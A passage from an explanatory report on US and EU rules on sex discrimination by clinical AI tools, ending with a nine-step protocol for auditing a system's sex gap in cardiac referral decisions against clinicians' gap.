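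*Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule, quotes the rule's ban on discrimination through such tools. The text reproduced by CustomsMobile (2024) also requires reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs measuring sex and certain other characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. These two duties took effect on May 1, 2025. It is less clear how the duty to identify tools applies to a language model that merely reads "woman" in a note, but the general ban does not depend on that.

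These provisions do not make it a defence that clinicians are as biased as the tool, or more so. The letter lists factors for judging a hospital's efforts to identify risk, such as its size, the information it had and whether it has a process for evaluating tools. A comparison with clinicians is not among them, though the list is not exhaustive. The letter also suggests checking whether a tool's output varies with the patient's sex, which is essentially a paired test.

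A difference in output is not automatically illegal. The rule lets a provider decline a service that it reasonably considers "not clinically appropriate for a particular individual", provided the decision does not rest on bias or serve as a pretext. This standard is closer to the medical evidence yardstick than to strict equal treatment. A hospital could still present clinician data as part of its reasonable efforts, but it is uncertain how much weight a regulator or court would give the data.

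Two changes in 2026 left this mostly intact. In June, HHS, the federal health department, announced that a court had voided the rule's gender-identity provisions and that the department would keep enforcing the remaining protections against sex discrimination. In July, HHS ended liability for unintended disparate effects under Title VI, which covers race, colour and national origin but not sex. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination under Title VI.

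The European Union's AI Act does not yet impose its main duties on high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments published in July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for products already covered by EU safety legislation. The 2027 date applies to emergency triage systems, and the 2028 date applies to many medical devices.

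The amendments also widen the legal basis for processing sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. They do not require anyone to look for bias, and Orrick describes no exemption for systems that perform as well as clinicians. A developer in late 2026 therefore cannot use parity with clinicians as a defence in either jurisdiction.

### Steps of a sound audit

1. Define one decision at one stage of care, such as whether to refer a patient for angiography after an abnormal stress test. Record who makes that decision now.
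2. Before running the system, write down the advice that the evidence supports for the male and female version of each case. Name the guideline and its year, and the troponin test and its thresholds. Where experts disagree, record a range.
3. Write about 100 cases that start from a complaint rather than a confirmed diagnosis. Include patients without heart disease, so that false alarms count, and vary age and race as well as sex.
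4. Fix the acceptable margin and the analysis in advance, and commit to publishing the result.
5. Run every version many times in separate sessions, with the settings and style of question that users will have. Repeat identical cases to measure random variation. Report the rates for women and men and the direction of the changes, because a flip rate alone can hide a gap.
6. Give the same text and answer options to clinicians who make this decision in practice. Each clinician should see a case in only one version, chosen at random, and should judge equal numbers of women and men. With 400 clinicians answering ten cases each, the auditor gets 2,000 judgments per sex and 20 for each version of each case. Because every clinician judges both sexes, differences in general caution largely cancel out.
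7. Have another randomly chosen group of clinicians answer with the system's advice, if the system is meant to advise them. Their gap matters more to patients than the system's own.
8. Calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the system's gap and the clinicians' gap, allowing for the limited number of cases and clinicians. Report cases with and without test results separately, along with missed disease and needless tests in each sex.
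9. After adoption, compare the hospital's own rates with those from before, using the same definitions. Follow the patients who were sent home for later heart attacks and deaths, and repeat the paired test whenever the developer changes the model.
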